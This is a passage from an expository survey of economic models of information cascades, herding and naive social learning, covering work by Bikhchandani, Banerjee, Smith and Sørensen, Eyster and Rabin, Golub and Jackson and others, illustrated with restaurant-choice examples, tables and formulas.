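After two diners, a correct cascade has begun with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and none with probability 0.21. If none has begun, the next two diners face the same chances. The probability that there is still no cascade is 0.04 after four diners and 0.0004 after ten. Since the chances are the same for every pair, the line eventually settles on the better restaurant with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75 percent, and on the worse one about 25 percent of the time. The general formula for the chance of ending up right is

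p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The same diners could avoid this waste by pooling their signals. At p = 0.7, the majority of 101 signals would be wrong fewer than 2 times in 100,000.

| Accuracy of each signal | Line ends up right | Majority of 101 pooled signals is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 75% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 86% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 94% | more than 99.99% |

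A diner who saw nobody else would be right 70 percent of the time, so watching a line of any length adds only about five percentage points. The order of the signals also matters. If the first four favour A, A, B and B, everyone goes to A, but if the same four arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone goes to B.

Undecided diners are equally likely to be right however they break the tie, but their rule can change the accuracy of everyone behind them by more than 14 percentage points. If they follow the earlier choices instead of tossing a coin, as they do in *Learning to Unlearn*, the cascade starts with the second diner, and the line is right only 70 percent of the time. If they follow their own signals, as they do in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the first two choices reveal both signals, and the line is right with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84.5 percent.

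No tie-breaking rule lets the line's choices reveal much more than this. The survey describes a "Two-Signal Principle", by which the choices never convey more information than two signals of the strongest kind. Someone who can infer more than one such signal from earlier choices will copy others regardless of their own signal, so their choice adds no information.

Under fairly general conditions, the 1992 paper proves that a cascade also eventually begins when signals can take more than two values, as long as the number of values is limited and none is conclusive. If people far down the line were still using their own signals, the many choices before them would all have been informative. Anyone could then infer the right answer almost for certain from those choices, and one more signal could not change their mind. This argument fails if some private signals are strong enough to overturn any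 belief short of certainty.

### Banerjee's version

Banerjee's formal model, which accompanies his restaurant example, has a range of options, only one of which pays anything. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and a signal is right with probability β. A wrong signal points to a random option, so two people practically never get the same wrong signal.

People without a signal copy someone who seems to have had one. Once two people have chosen the same option, everyone else follows them, unless their own signal matches something that an earlier person chose. The third person can reason that the first must have had a signal, and that the second is more likely to have made the same choice if the first was right. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option is

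(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)]

If half the people have signals and half the signals are right, this is one third, even in a population of millions. If everyone had chosen independently, about a quarter of them would have found the right option. Copying gives most groups a much better result, but it can also cause a whole group to fail.

### Cascades and herds

Banerjee calls this outcome "herd behavior", and many writers use "herd" and "cascade" interchangeably. In a cascade, though, the next choice reveals nothing about the chooser's private signal. A herd only requires that everyone from some point on makes the same choice. Some of them might have chosen differently if their signals had been different, so their choices can still reveal information.

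Suppose the odds on A are 3 to 1, most diners have signals that are right 70 percent of the time, and one diner in 20 has a signal that is right 95 percent of the time. Diners with ordinary signals all go to A, but one with a strong signal for B would go to B. Each further choice of A is therefore weak evidence that the diner had no strong signal for B, and it raises the odds on A by about 5 percent. A cascade doesn't begin until about 40 such choices in a row have pushed the odds past 19 to 1, when even a strong signal can't outweigh them. If B is the better restaurant, the chance of a run that long is only 14 percent.

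A herd can also form without becoming a cascade. In what the survey calls a limit cascade, each person still has some chance of breaking away, but this chance shrinks so fast that eventually nobody does. Someone counting customers could not tell the two apart. A cascade does not always produce a herd, because news or a better-informed latecomer can end it.

### What each person withholds

A third diner who has seen two people choose A but has a signal for B would be right 57 percent of the time at A and 43 percent at B. Choosing B would help later diners by revealing that signal, but it would lower the third diner's own chance of being right. Banerjee calls this effect on others the herd externality, and economists also call it an informational externality.

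The group could gain much more than the early choosers would lose. In a line of 1,000 diners, about 750 on average end up at the better restaurant. If the first 101 chose without seeing one another's choices, and everyone else could see all 101, the average would be about 970. The first 101 would make about five more mistakes in total than they do when they can see earlier choices, but the other 899 would almost certainly all be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better when the early choices stay hidden for a while, and Banerjee concludes the same. In the example where a third of groups never find the right option, if the first 20 people couldn't see one another's choices, the rest would find it about 98 percent of the time.

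But each of those 20 people would rather see what others chose, so someone has to make them choose without looking. Banerjee considers paying extra to the first person who finds the right option, which delays copying. Patents and academic credit work somewhat like this, but it is hard to see how anyone could reward diners for originality.

A slightly better-informed first diner can make the whole line less accurate. Suppose the first diner's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent. The second diner defers to the first, as does everyone after, and the line is right 71 percent of the time. If the first diner's signal is right only 69 percent of the time, the second diner follows their own signal, so later diners can infer two signals from the first two choices instead of one. The line is then right about 80 percent of the time.

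It would therefore help if the best-informed people went last. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt this would happen by itself. If people could choose when to act, they would all want to wait to see what others did, but the best-informed person would have the least to gain from waiting and would probably go first.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of 10,000 diners rests on the same evidence as a cascade of three. With coin-toss ties and p = 0.7, the public odds in favor of A remain 3.05 to 1. If a newspaper reports that B is better, the next diner will use their own signal again if the report lowers those odds below 7 to 3. A report that is right just 57 percent of the time is enough, although it is much weaker evidence than one diner's signal.

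The report makes the next choice informative, and the people in line may then settle on either restaurant. This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment, or because an option works better if others use it too, a larger majority is usually harder to shift.

Once a cascade has begun, any public news is welcome, because people's choices have already stopped revealing new information. News that arrives earlier can make later choices less accurate. Suppose a review that is right 71 percent of the time appears before anyone has chosen. It outweighs each private signal, so everyone follows it and is right 71 percent of the time. The review raises the first two diners' accuracy by one percentage point, but those far down the line would have been right 75 percent of the time without it. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore question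 whether health authorities should always rush to publish weak findings, such as early reports on the benefits of oat bran.

Repeated public news eventually leads people to the correct choice, because each item adds to a record that everyone can see. In a numerical example with p = 0.75, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 without public news. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

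Real examples are harder to interpret. The 1992 paper describes a New Mexico village where 60 percent of growers had adopted a high-yielding hybrid maize by 1947, but only 3 percent still used it two years later. This may have been a cascade that broke, but the villagers had decided the maize tasted worse, so they were learning from results, which the basic model leaves out.

### Where social sampling differs

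A full restaurant can be stronger evidence under social sampling than in a cascade. If 99 percent of social samplers are at A and their assumptions are right, the evidence favours A by 99 to 1. A night that is bad for A and good for B would reduce the odds to 42 to 1 and A's share to about 98 percent. In a cascade, 99 percent of diners may be at A when the evidence favours it by only 3 to 1, and a little news against A could start diners moving to B.

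| | Cascade model | Social sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | All earlier choices in order, and one private signal | The previous period's choices, and the latest public signals |
| How often they choose | Once each, one after another | Repeatedly, all in the same period |
| How they choose | They take the likeliest option | They match the probabilities |
| Effect of fresh evidence | None once a cascade begins | Every new signal changes the shares |

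To find out which differences matter, we can keep the cascade model and change only how people choose. The diners still arrive one at a time with private signals, but each now picks a restaurant with a probability equal to the chance they give it of being better. The first diner goes to A 70 percent of the time if their signal favors A, and 30 percent of the time if it favors B. Seeing that diner choose A multiplies the odds that A is better by only 1.4 instead of 2.3, so early choices reveal less than before.

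However, every choice is informative. When the public belief in A is 90 percent, a diner goes to A with probability 0.95 after a signal for A and 0.79 after a signal for B. No cascade can start, and the public belief slowly approaches certainty. By a rough calculation, the remaining doubt in a line that has found the better restaurant averages about 5 percent after 100 people and 0.5 percent after 1,000. Each diner must also know that the others are matching and interpret the whole sequence of choices accordingly, which takes far more work than social sampling.

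Finely graded choices have a similar effect, because they too can vary with every signal. Banerjee suggests that investors would reveal more of what they know if they could vary how much they invest, though many investments, such as machines, come in only a few sizes.

If the diners again pick the restaurant most likely to be best, and all their signals are public, they will still often go against their own signals, as they do in a cascade. But later diners can see every earlier signal, so if the early ones were misleading, later ones will eventually outweigh them and people will switch. Public signals are therefore enough to prevent a permanent mistake, even if nobody matches probabilities.

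Social sampling uses public signals but still needs matching, because its members see only the latest signals and the previous shares. If they all picked the leader, the shares would no longer record the older evidence. For a group to keep learning, each signal has to have some effect that later people can see. A public record shows them the signal itself, while in social sampling the signal changes the shares. Once a cascade has begun, private signals no longer affect people's choices, so later people can't learn about those signals by watching what others choose.

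Social samplers also choose repeatedly, but if the diners in a cascade at A come back the next night with no new evidence, they will all choose A again. Now suppose each diner gets a fresh private signal and remembers the first one. Two signals for B lower a diner's odds on A from 3.05 to 0.56, so that diner switches to B. When all the diners who had copied choose again at the same moment, about 49 percent switch if B is better, but only 9 percent if A is. In a large group, anyone who sees the new share of diners at each restaurant can tell which is better.

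If the same diners come back one at a time, a cascade can start again almost at once. When the first diner stays at A, the others learn that this diner did not have two signals for B, and the public odds on A rise to 5.4 to 1. Two signals for B would then only bring the next diner to even odds between A and B.

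## What private evidence a sequence of copiers needs to reach the right choice

A person with strong enough private evidence could break a wrong consensus before it becomes a cascade. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) works this idea out for people who choose one at a time, see all the earlier choices and reason perfectly. When there are only two possibilities, such as A or B being the better restaurant, wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals are bounded, as the abstract of an earlier version with the same title states (Smith and Sørensen, 1996). Bounded signals are limited in strength, so none can overturn a strong enough belief, even one short of certainty.

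### One bounded signal and one unbounded

A signal's strength is how sure a diner would be after seeing only that signal. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, each diner is 70 percent sure, from that signal alone, that one restaurant or the other is better. These signals are bounded because none can overturn a public belief above 70 percent.

Suppose instead that a diner's own signal could leave them with any degree of belief in A from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely. These signals are unbounded, and a diner who saw no one else's choice would be right 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the odds on A are L to 1 and the next diner chooses A, the odds on A become (L + 2) to 1. If the next diner chooses B, the odds on B become (2 + 1/L) to 1.

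After ten diners in a row have chosen A, the odds on A are 21 to 1. If the eleventh chooses B, the odds shift to about 2 to 1 in favour of B, because only a diner whose private evidence for B outweighed those ten choices would choose it. Such a diner is sure to come along eventually if B is the better restaurant. If A is better, about 64 percent of lines never contain a wrong choice.

### Why the public belief has to settle

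The proof uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose the public belief in A is 0.90 in the example with evenly spread signals. The next diner chooses A with probability 0.972, which raises the belief to 0.917, or B with probability 0.028, which lowers it to 0.321. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.90. The public belief is a martingale with any signals, because anyone who expected to be more confident in A tomorrow would have reason to be more confident today.

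A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must settle down. If the belief kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a gambler could make unlimited profits by buying bets on A at 0.3 and selling them at 0.7, which is impossible when prices are fair on average. The belief can settle only where no signal would change what people do, because otherwise each new choice would move it again.

With unbounded signals, the public belief can settle only at 0 or 1. It can't settle at certainty in the wrong restaurant because it is calibrated, meaning that of all the lines that reach a 99 percent belief in B, B is better in 99 percent. The belief therefore approaches certainty in the better restaurant. Each person who breaks with the consensus moves the public belief to their own side of one half. This can happen only a finite number of times if the belief is to settle near certainty, so from some point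 on everyone chooses correctly.

With bounded signals, the public belief can stop short of certainty. Suppose a diner's own belief in A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70. As one diner after another chooses A, the public belief rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.68, approaching 0.70 without reaching it. This is a limit cascade, in which a herd forms although no true cascade ever begins. The public belief converges to either 0.70 or 0.30, so the herd is wrong 30 percent of the time, only a modest improvement on the 40 percent error rate of diners who see nobody else.

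A group with bounded signals may do better if it faces many related questions. In *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026), people compare two items at a time from a long list, and each person sees the earlier verdicts on the same pair. They soon herd on every pair, and when signals are right 70 percent of the time, about 15 percent of these herds are wrong. Someone who combines the verdicts on all the pairs can still make a short list that very probably includes the top items.

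### More than two possibilities

With two possibilities, the group's starting belief doesn't affect whether wrong herds can form, provided it rules out neither. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, shows that the starting belief can matter with three possibilities.

In one of Chen's examples, investors decide in turn whether to buy a large amount of an asset that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying earns 1 if the asset is undervalued, because its price will rebound, or overvalued, because the investor can profit from the bubble. Buying loses 1 if the asset is fairly valued, and not buying earns 0. Each investor privately sees the sum of a number (1 for undervalued, 2 for fairly valued, 3 for overvalued) and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

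Extreme signals can make undervaluation or overvaluation nearly certain, but no signal can do this for a fair price. The strongest evidence for a fair price is a signal of exactly 2, which is only about 1.6 times as likely under a fair price as under either alternative. If investors initially give undervaluation a probability of 40 percent, a fair price 20 percent and overvaluation 40 percent, that signal raises the probability of a fair price from 20 to 29 percent. Everyone therefore buys regardless of their signal, and nobody learns anything from anyone else.

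In 2024, as Chen recounts, Kartik, Lee, Liu and Rappoport proposed a condition called excludability that rules out such failures. For any two actions, signals must be able to give arbitrarily strong evidence for the possibilities in which the first is better against those in which the second is better, and vice versa. When this condition holds, people learn to choose correctly from any starting belief. The investors' signals don't meet it because they can't give strong evidence for a fair price against the other two possibilities together.

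However, failing the test does not always lead to a herd. Suppose investors can also sell a small amount, which earns 2 if the asset is overvalued and loses 2 otherwise. With the same starting belief, anyone whose signal is above about 2.8 now sells, so each purchase again carries information: it indicates that the buyer's signal was not very high. If overvaluation comes to look unlikely, investors only have to tell a fair price from undervaluation, which a high signal lets them do. Chen proves that the group now learns from every starting belief, even though the comparison between buying and not buying is unchanged and excludability still fails.

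Chen's own condition, escapability, applies to each action separately. An action is escapable if signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence that it is not the best one. Buying is escapable once selling is possible, because buying is then best only if the asset is undervalued, and a high enough signal can make that arbitrarily unlikely. If any action is not escapable, a wrong herd can form from at least some starting beliefs. Even if every action is escapable, the group may not learn the right choice, because strong evidence against an action may be divided among several alternatives, none of which looks better by itself.

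In a more severe failure, wrong herds are possible from every starting belief that rules nothing out. This happens when signals can't strongly favor one particular possibility in which an action is wrong over one in which it is right. Chen gives an example in which investors' noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes large positive errors more common than a bell curve does. Even the highest signal can then multiply the odds of a fair price against undervaluation by at most 2.7, and the odds of overvaluation against undervaluation by at most 7.4. Once investors are sure enough of undervaluation, no signal will stop them buying.

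The starting belief matters in a case between these two. Chen goes back to two actions and replaces the bell curve with artificial signals. A large negative number is strong evidence of undervaluation, and a large positive one is strong evidence of overvaluation. A number just below zero nearly rules out undervaluation, and one just above zero nearly rules out overvaluation, but neither helps to separate the two possibilities that remain.

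Suppose the starting probabilities are 3/14 for undervalued, 8/14 for fair and 3/14 for overvalued. If everyone buys, each purchase halves the gap between 1 and the odds of undervaluation against a fair price, so the odds rise from 0.375 to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.92. The odds of overvaluation against a fair price rise in the same way. The public belief therefore approaches one third for each possibility, and at that belief no signal would stop anyone buying. Investors can therefore go on buying forever even if the price is fair.

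Now suppose the starting probabilities are 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. After two purchases, the odds of undervaluation against a fair price have passed 1, and the odds of overvaluation against a fair price have reached 0.72. From then on, only investors with a signal just below zero would decline to buy. Such signals are equally common under a fair price and overvaluation, so further purchases leave the odds of overvaluation at 0.72. Each further purchase raises the odds of undervaluation by about 0.14, and these odds have no upper limit. A long run of purchases now leads investors towards certainty that the asset is undervalued, and if it isn't, someone will eventually decline to buy.

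Unless investors begin at a belief where everyone buys whatever their signals, a starting belief chosen at random leads to a wrong herd with probability zero. This dependence on the starting belief disappears if Chen changes the signals very slightly in one direction, which makes wrong herds possible from every starting belief. They are also possible from every starting belief when the signals follow the original bell curve and investors can only buy or not buy.

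The complication disappears when the possibilities have a natural order, each action is best over an unbroken range of them, and higher signals always favour higher possibilities. Deciding how much to pay for a meal of unknown quality is probably such a problem. If the signal in such a problem is the truth plus noise, normally distributed noise is enough for learning, but Gumbel noise is not.

### Right eventually, but how soon?

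Certainty of success in the end is compatible with a great many mistakes on the way. In 2019 Rosenberg and Vieille proposed a stricter standard, which Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, adopt: learning is efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices, over an endless line, is finite. Let F(x) be the chance that a diner's own signal leaves them with a belief of x or less in A. When the two restaurants start out equally likely and signals treat them alike, learning is efficient exactly when

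∫₀¹ 1/F(x) dx < ∞

The reason is roughly that if a wrong herd has reduced the public belief in the truth to x, only a diner with a private signal strong enough to outweigh that belief will break the herd. If F(x) is the chance that a diner has such a signal, the wait for one is on the order of 1/F(x) choices. When F(x) shrinks like x^α near zero, the integral of 1/F(x) near zero is finite if α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. A larger α means strong signals are rarer.

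The table gives rough calculations for lines of a million diners.

| How a lone diner's belief is distributed | α | Lone diner is right | At least 99% sure alone | Average wrong choices in the first million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near 0 or 100% | 1/2 | 82% | 13% | about 1 |
| Evenly from 0 to 100% | 1 | 75% | 2% | about 7 |
| Mostly near 50% | 2 | 69% | 0.06% | about 600 |
| As bell-curve signals imply | none | 70% | 0.006% | more than 3,000 |
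| Always 30% or 70% | none | 70% | 0 | about 250,000 |

Only the line in the top row is efficient. When beliefs are evenly spread, the total number of wrong choices grows without limit as the line gets longer, but so slowly that few groups would notice. A line of a million people makes about seven wrong choices, and a line ten times as long makes only about one more.

Bell-curve signals are a more serious case because they are common in models and measurements. Very strong signals are so rare under a bell curve that even a long run of identical choices adds little evidence. If a lone diner is right 70 percent of the time, the odds that the shared choice is right are about 9 to 1 after ten identical choices in a row, 28 to 1 after a hundred, 62 to 1 after a thousand, and only about 350 to 1 after a million. Eleven diners who told one another their signals would typically have as much evidence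 as a run of a million identical choices.

Over any realistic period, a group can do better with a bounded signal than with an unbounded one. If diners' beliefs were spread evenly between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, one line in a thousand would settle permanently on the wrong restaurant. On average, diners would make about 1,000 wrong choices per million, compared with more than 3,000 under the unbounded bell curve.

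Brandl and colleagues ask whether a planner could speed up learning by deciding what each person is told about earlier choices and by paying people to choose one option. For signals with α of 1 or more, they prove that no combination of the two makes learning efficient on a limited budget. Precise information about earlier choices leads people to ignore their own signals, so their choices reveal little, while vague information leads to more mistakes.

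The planner could pay diners to choose the less popular restaurant. Anyone who then turned down the money would strengthen the public belief in the popular one, so the next offer would have to be larger. But few people would accept, and Brandl and colleagues show that a planner who could promise unlimited sums might spend almost nothing. A planner who could tell people how to use their signals would not need payments. Making the signals public would also work, even if they were bounded. Brandl and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learning becomes efficient because people slightly underestimate how informative others' signals are.

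### When results are public but choices are not

Strong private signals can do harm if people see one another's results but not their choices. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of farmers who see their neighbours' harvests but not how they planted. Of two techniques, the one that suits the local soil gives a good harvest three times in four, and the other does so one time in four. When the public belief favours neither technique, all farmers follow their own signals, and a good harvest is equally likely whichever technique is right. Farmers therefore learn nothing from the harvests about which technique is right, and the public belief stays even.

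Suppose the farmers' private beliefs are evenly spread over a range centred on 50 percent. If the range is narrower than roughly 30 to 70 percent, farmers learn the right technique from almost any starting belief. Their own signals are weak, so once the public belief leans a little further one way, everyone can tell which technique others are using and can judge it by the harvests. If the range is wider, farmers' choices are harder to guess, and the public belief can drift back to 50 percent and stay there. Farmers then use the right technique about 60 percent of the time if the range is just over the 30 to 70 percent limit, and 75 percent of the time if it runs from 0 to 100 percent. Private signals that produce the full 0 to 100 percent range guarantee success for diners who see each other's choices.

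The result depends on people seeing only whether a harvest was good or bad. Danenberg and Wolitzky expect learning to succeed in nearly all cases with three or more possible outcomes, because a coincidence that hides the truth would have to hold for every outcome. They also note that precise signals help in a related model where a very large crowd acts in every period. Smith and Sørensen earlier found a similar trap when people choose in sequence and see past choices but want different things. The public belief can settle at a point where nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices, and people of each type keep splitting between two actions.

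### Signals that repeat one another

All the results so far assume that, given the truth, each person's signal is independent of everyone else's. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) instead lets each signal repeat the previous person's with a fixed probability, as might happen if both people read the same newsletter. In this model, where signals are bounded and everyone knows how often they repeat, a herd always forms.

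The share of herds that are wrong rises and falls as repetition becomes more likely. In the paper's example, A starts with a 60 percent chance of being right, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. With independent signals, 22 percent of herds are wrong. As the chance of repetition rises to just under one third, this share increases to about 25 percent, with a small drop on the way. At one third, it falls back to about 22 percent.

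Below that point, if the first two people choose B, everyone after them does too. Above it, two choices of B don't convince the third person, because the second signal may only have repeated the first. The third person therefore still uses their own signal, and later people learn from that choice. Awaya and Krishna prove that the figure rises and drops in this way infinitely often as repetition becomes more likely. When the signals are only slightly more reliable than the starting belief, some repetition is better than none.

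### What everyone has to work out

These theorems make strong assumptions about the people in line. Each person must know how likely every signal is under every possibility, know that everyone else knows this and reasons by Bayes' rule, and work through the earlier choices in order. With evenly spread signals, five choices of A in a row bring the odds to 11 to 1 in favor of A. Someone who treated all five as independent would multiply together five odds of 3 to 1 and get 243 to 1. They would need a far stronger signal to choose B, and if others reasoned the same way, wrong herds would be much harder to break.

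The order of the choices can matter more than their number. If 100 diners choose A and the next chooses B, the evidence favours B by 2 to 1. If the diner who chose B came first and the next 100 chose A, the evidence favours A by 200 to 1. Someone who knew only that A had 100 customers and B had one could not tell these cases apart.

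## What a popularity count reveals when choices share a source

Ana has a private signal that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, so she goes to A. Ben and Carla know nothing about either place and copy her. Dan sees three people at A and assumes each had an independent signal. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, he puts the chance that A is better at 93 percent, when the evidence supports only 70 percent.

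Dan's mistake is redundancy neglect: he treats several choices as separate evidence when they rest on the same source. The social samplers that Krafft and colleagues describe rely on popularity at least as heavily as Dan does, but they avoid this mistake because they use popularity only once, as a prior.

### How early signals multiply

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who assume every earlier choice rests on private evidence alone. They assume this because they never consider that others learn from one another, not because they think others are too foolish to do so. They act one at a time, see all earlier actions, and reveal exactly how confident they are, as investors might by choosing how much to invest.

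This ought to be an easy setting. The last person's belief already contains all the earlier signals, so a rational newcomer only has to add one more. A naive newcomer adds up the beliefs of everyone ahead. If s₁ is the first person's signal in log odds, s₂ the second's and so on, this happens:

| Person | Rational belief | Naive belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | s₁ + s₂ | s₁ + s₂ |
| 3rd | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃ |
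| 4th | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ | 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄ |
| 10th | each signal once | 256s₁ + 128s₂ + 64s₃ + … |

From the second person on, a naive person t counts the first signal 2^(t−2) times, which is always half the total weight. Suppose signals can have any strength, but the first ten each favour one restaurant by 7 to 3. The first two favour B and the next eight favour A. A rational tenth person would put the odds at about 160 to 1 in favour of A. The naive tenth person counts the ten signals as 384 for B and 128 for A, and is practically certain of B.

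Eyster and Rabin simulated this process with signals that leave a lone person's belief evenly spread between 0 and 100 percent. Rational people with such signals always learn the truth eventually, but about 11 percent of the naive lines became certain of the wrong answer. Rational people could never be confidently wrong that often, whatever they saw of one another. If two possibilities start out equally likely, a rational person has at most a 1 in 99 chance of being at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one.

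Naive people looked better at first. By the fifth person, 83 percent of the naive lines were more than 95 percent sure of the truth, compared with 72 percent of the rational lines. By the tenth, 94 percent of the rational lines were that sure, compared with 89 percent of the naive lines.

Naive beliefs also drift towards whichever option they already favour, because each newcomer counts the old evidence again. Beliefs that stay moderate are therefore evidence against the favoured option. If a long run of naive people are all between 90 and 99 percent sure that A is better, B is probably better, since only strong signals for B could have kept them from becoming nearly certain of A.

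In the simplest cascade model, naive diners make the same choices as rational ones. But when 100 people are at restaurant A, a rational diner infers that their choices reflect about two signals, while a naive diner infers 100. A weak newspaper report that would break a rational cascade should therefore have no effect on a naive one.

Watching others can even leave naive people worse off. Suppose people state a probability, and their penalty is the fourth power of its distance from the truth. In the simulated example, naive people lose about 1/9 on average in the long run, while someone who always says 50 percent loses 1/16. With a squared penalty, naive people do better than that person, because they still lose about 1/9 while always saying 50 percent loses 1/4.

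### A little over-counting is enough

Even people less naive than this can go badly wrong. In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) consider people who give the shared view of several recent predecessors even slightly more weight than a single opinion. If everyone does this and nobody gives a predecessor negative weight, the group can become certain of the wrong answer, even when private signals are unbounded.

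If people treat the agreement of the last ten choosers as worth 1.1 opinions, the weight of the group's old evidence grows each time people pass it on, much as it does with a popularity exponent of 1.1. Being sceptical of each individual is not enough to prevent this, because someone who gives each of ten people half the weight they deserve still counts them as five opinions.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate the problem using doctors who see what their colleagues prescribe but not how the patients fare. A good drug cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. The first doctor to cure someone with a drug therefore has 2-to-1 evidence that it is good. Each later failure multiplies those odds by 8/9, so after six failures the doctor should stop prescribing it.

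Later doctors who adopt the drug are only copying, so they should drop it after the same six failures. In one version of the model, an average of 730 doctors adopt a bad drug before anyone sees enough failures to reject it. Six failures should still be enough for a rational doctor who has watched all of them, but a naive doctor who counted 700 adoptions as 700 cures would need about 4,100.

The example is syphilis, which doctors treated mainly with mercury for about 400 years. Eyster and Rabin think it very unlikely that the benefits outweighed the harm, but acknowledge this is hard to prove even now. The history illustrates how such an error might persist, but it is weak evidence that redundancy neglect caused it.

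### When to go against the people ahead

Counting each signal only once sometimes requires subtracting the repeats. Suppose a restaurant critic favours A by 5 to 1. Two locals read the review, add what they know, and each end up favouring A by only 2 to 1. A tourist can see all three opinions.

Each local's own evidence must have multiplied the odds by 2/5. The tourist should therefore start with the critic's 5 to 1 and multiply by 2/5 twice, which gives 4 to 5. Everyone the tourist can see favours A, but their combined evidence slightly favours B. In log odds, the calculation is

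first local + second local − critic

The subtraction is necessary because both locals had already taken the review into account. If the critic had liked A more and the locals had still ended up at 2 to 1, the tourist should think less of A. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation.

The effect can be stronger when people choose in groups. Suppose three diners choose first, each 60 percent sure of A, and three more are also each 60 percent sure of A after seeing those choices. The first three opinions together make A 77 percent likely, so each of the second three must have had evidence against A to end up at only 60 percent. All the evidence together makes A 23 percent likely, so an observer who saw all six leaning towards A should go to B.

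The published version, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, shows that, in general, rational people imitate, on net, at most one person in any interconnected set. Naive people also do this if each sees only the person directly ahead, because they can't count anyone earlier twice. A social sampler who asks one random resident where they ate can't double-count either.

### Sources that nobody can see

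The tourist could subtract the review's influence only after reading the review. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) studies rational people who can't see what their neighbours have in common. In its model, people arrive in generations, get private signals with bell-curve noise, and see exactly what everyone in the previous generation believed, but nothing earlier.

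Suppose each generation has 100 people. Someone in the second generation sees 100 independent beliefs and adds their own signal, which makes 101 signals. Someone in the third generation also sees 100 beliefs, but each combines the same 100 old signals with one new one. If this person could see the first generation's beliefs, they could subtract the shared part and recover all 100 new signals. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the second generation is confident because of its own evidence or because of luck in the evidence it inherited. The 100 beliefs are therefore worth only about 102 independent signals, although they draw on 200.

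Dasaratha and He prove that in the long run such a group gains at most two signals per generation, however large the generations are. The group still learns the truth eventually, but it wastes nearly all its evidence, even though everyone is rational and reveals exactly what they believe. Social samplers also see only the previous period, but new evidence reaches them separately as public signals, so they don't need to infer it from other people's beliefs.

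Adding links between people can therefore help or harm, because it gives them more to observe but also more sources in common. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, find a similar conflict when people reveal only which of two actions they chose. In their example, three diners choose in turn between A and B, each with a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, and anyone who is undecided goes to B. The third diner sees both earlier choices and is right 97 percent of the time if the second couldn't see the first, because the two choices are then independent, but only 94 percent of the time if the second could. In that case, whenever the first goes to B, the second does too, regardless of their own signal, so the third learns nothing from the second's choice.

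The extra link harms the third diner by making the second diner's choice depend less on private evidence. It doesn't make the second diner worse off, because they could always ignore it.

With a different mix of signals, the extra link helps. Suppose 30 percent of diners know for certain which restaurant is better, and the rest have signals that are right 60 percent of the time. If the second diner sees the first diner's choice and goes elsewhere, the third can infer that the second knows which restaurant is better. If the second had chosen alone, the third could not tell from the same disagreement which of the two to believe. The third diner is right 86 percent of the time with the link and 83 percent without it.

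Noguchi and colleagues find that the best arrangement depends on how common conclusive signals are. When they are rare, it is best for everyone except the last person to choose without seeing earlier choices. As they become more common, fewer people should act as these "guinea pigs", until it is best for everyone to see all earlier choices. This happens sooner when ordinary signals are less accurate.

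### Repeated averaging

A group can judge well despite double-counting if the repetition is spread widely enough. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) study people who each start with an independent, noisy estimate of a number, such as the percentage of good meals a restaurant serves. In each round, they replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, without correcting for information they have heard before. Economists call this the DeGroot rule.

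If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through other people, and the estimates don't cycle, the estimates all converge to the same weighted average of the starting estimates. Each person's weight is their influence, which is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives them. Suppose Ana listens equally to Ben and Carla, Ben listens only to Ana, and Carla listens only to Ben. Then Ana and Ben each have an influence of 0.4, and Carla has 0.2.

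Golub and Jackson prove that a group's shared estimate approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. When attention is mutual and people weight their contacts equally, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contact counts.

Suppose 1,000 residents stand in a circle, and each listens to both neighbours and to one celebrity, who listens to all of them. The celebrity has 1,000 of the 4,000 total contacts, and so has an influence of one quarter. It would still be one quarter in a town of a million. If starting estimates are typically off by 10 points, the town's shared estimate will typically be off by 2.5, whereas a simple average of all 1,001 estimates would be off by about 0.3. A small group that gets a steady share of everyone's attention causes the same problem, even if most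 people hear from it only indirectly.

The first person in Eyster and Rabin's naive line is an extreme case, with half the total weight no matter how long the line gets. A second problem is that the line's members become more confident every time they repeat old evidence, whereas averaging can't produce a shared estimate more extreme than everyone's starting estimate.

Averaging can also waste information when few people start with any. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), a signal's weight depends on how much of the network is closer to it than to any other signal. The final opinion may then reflect only a fraction of the signals, even in networks where it would reflect all of them if everyone started with one.

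### Treating current beliefs as a summary of the past

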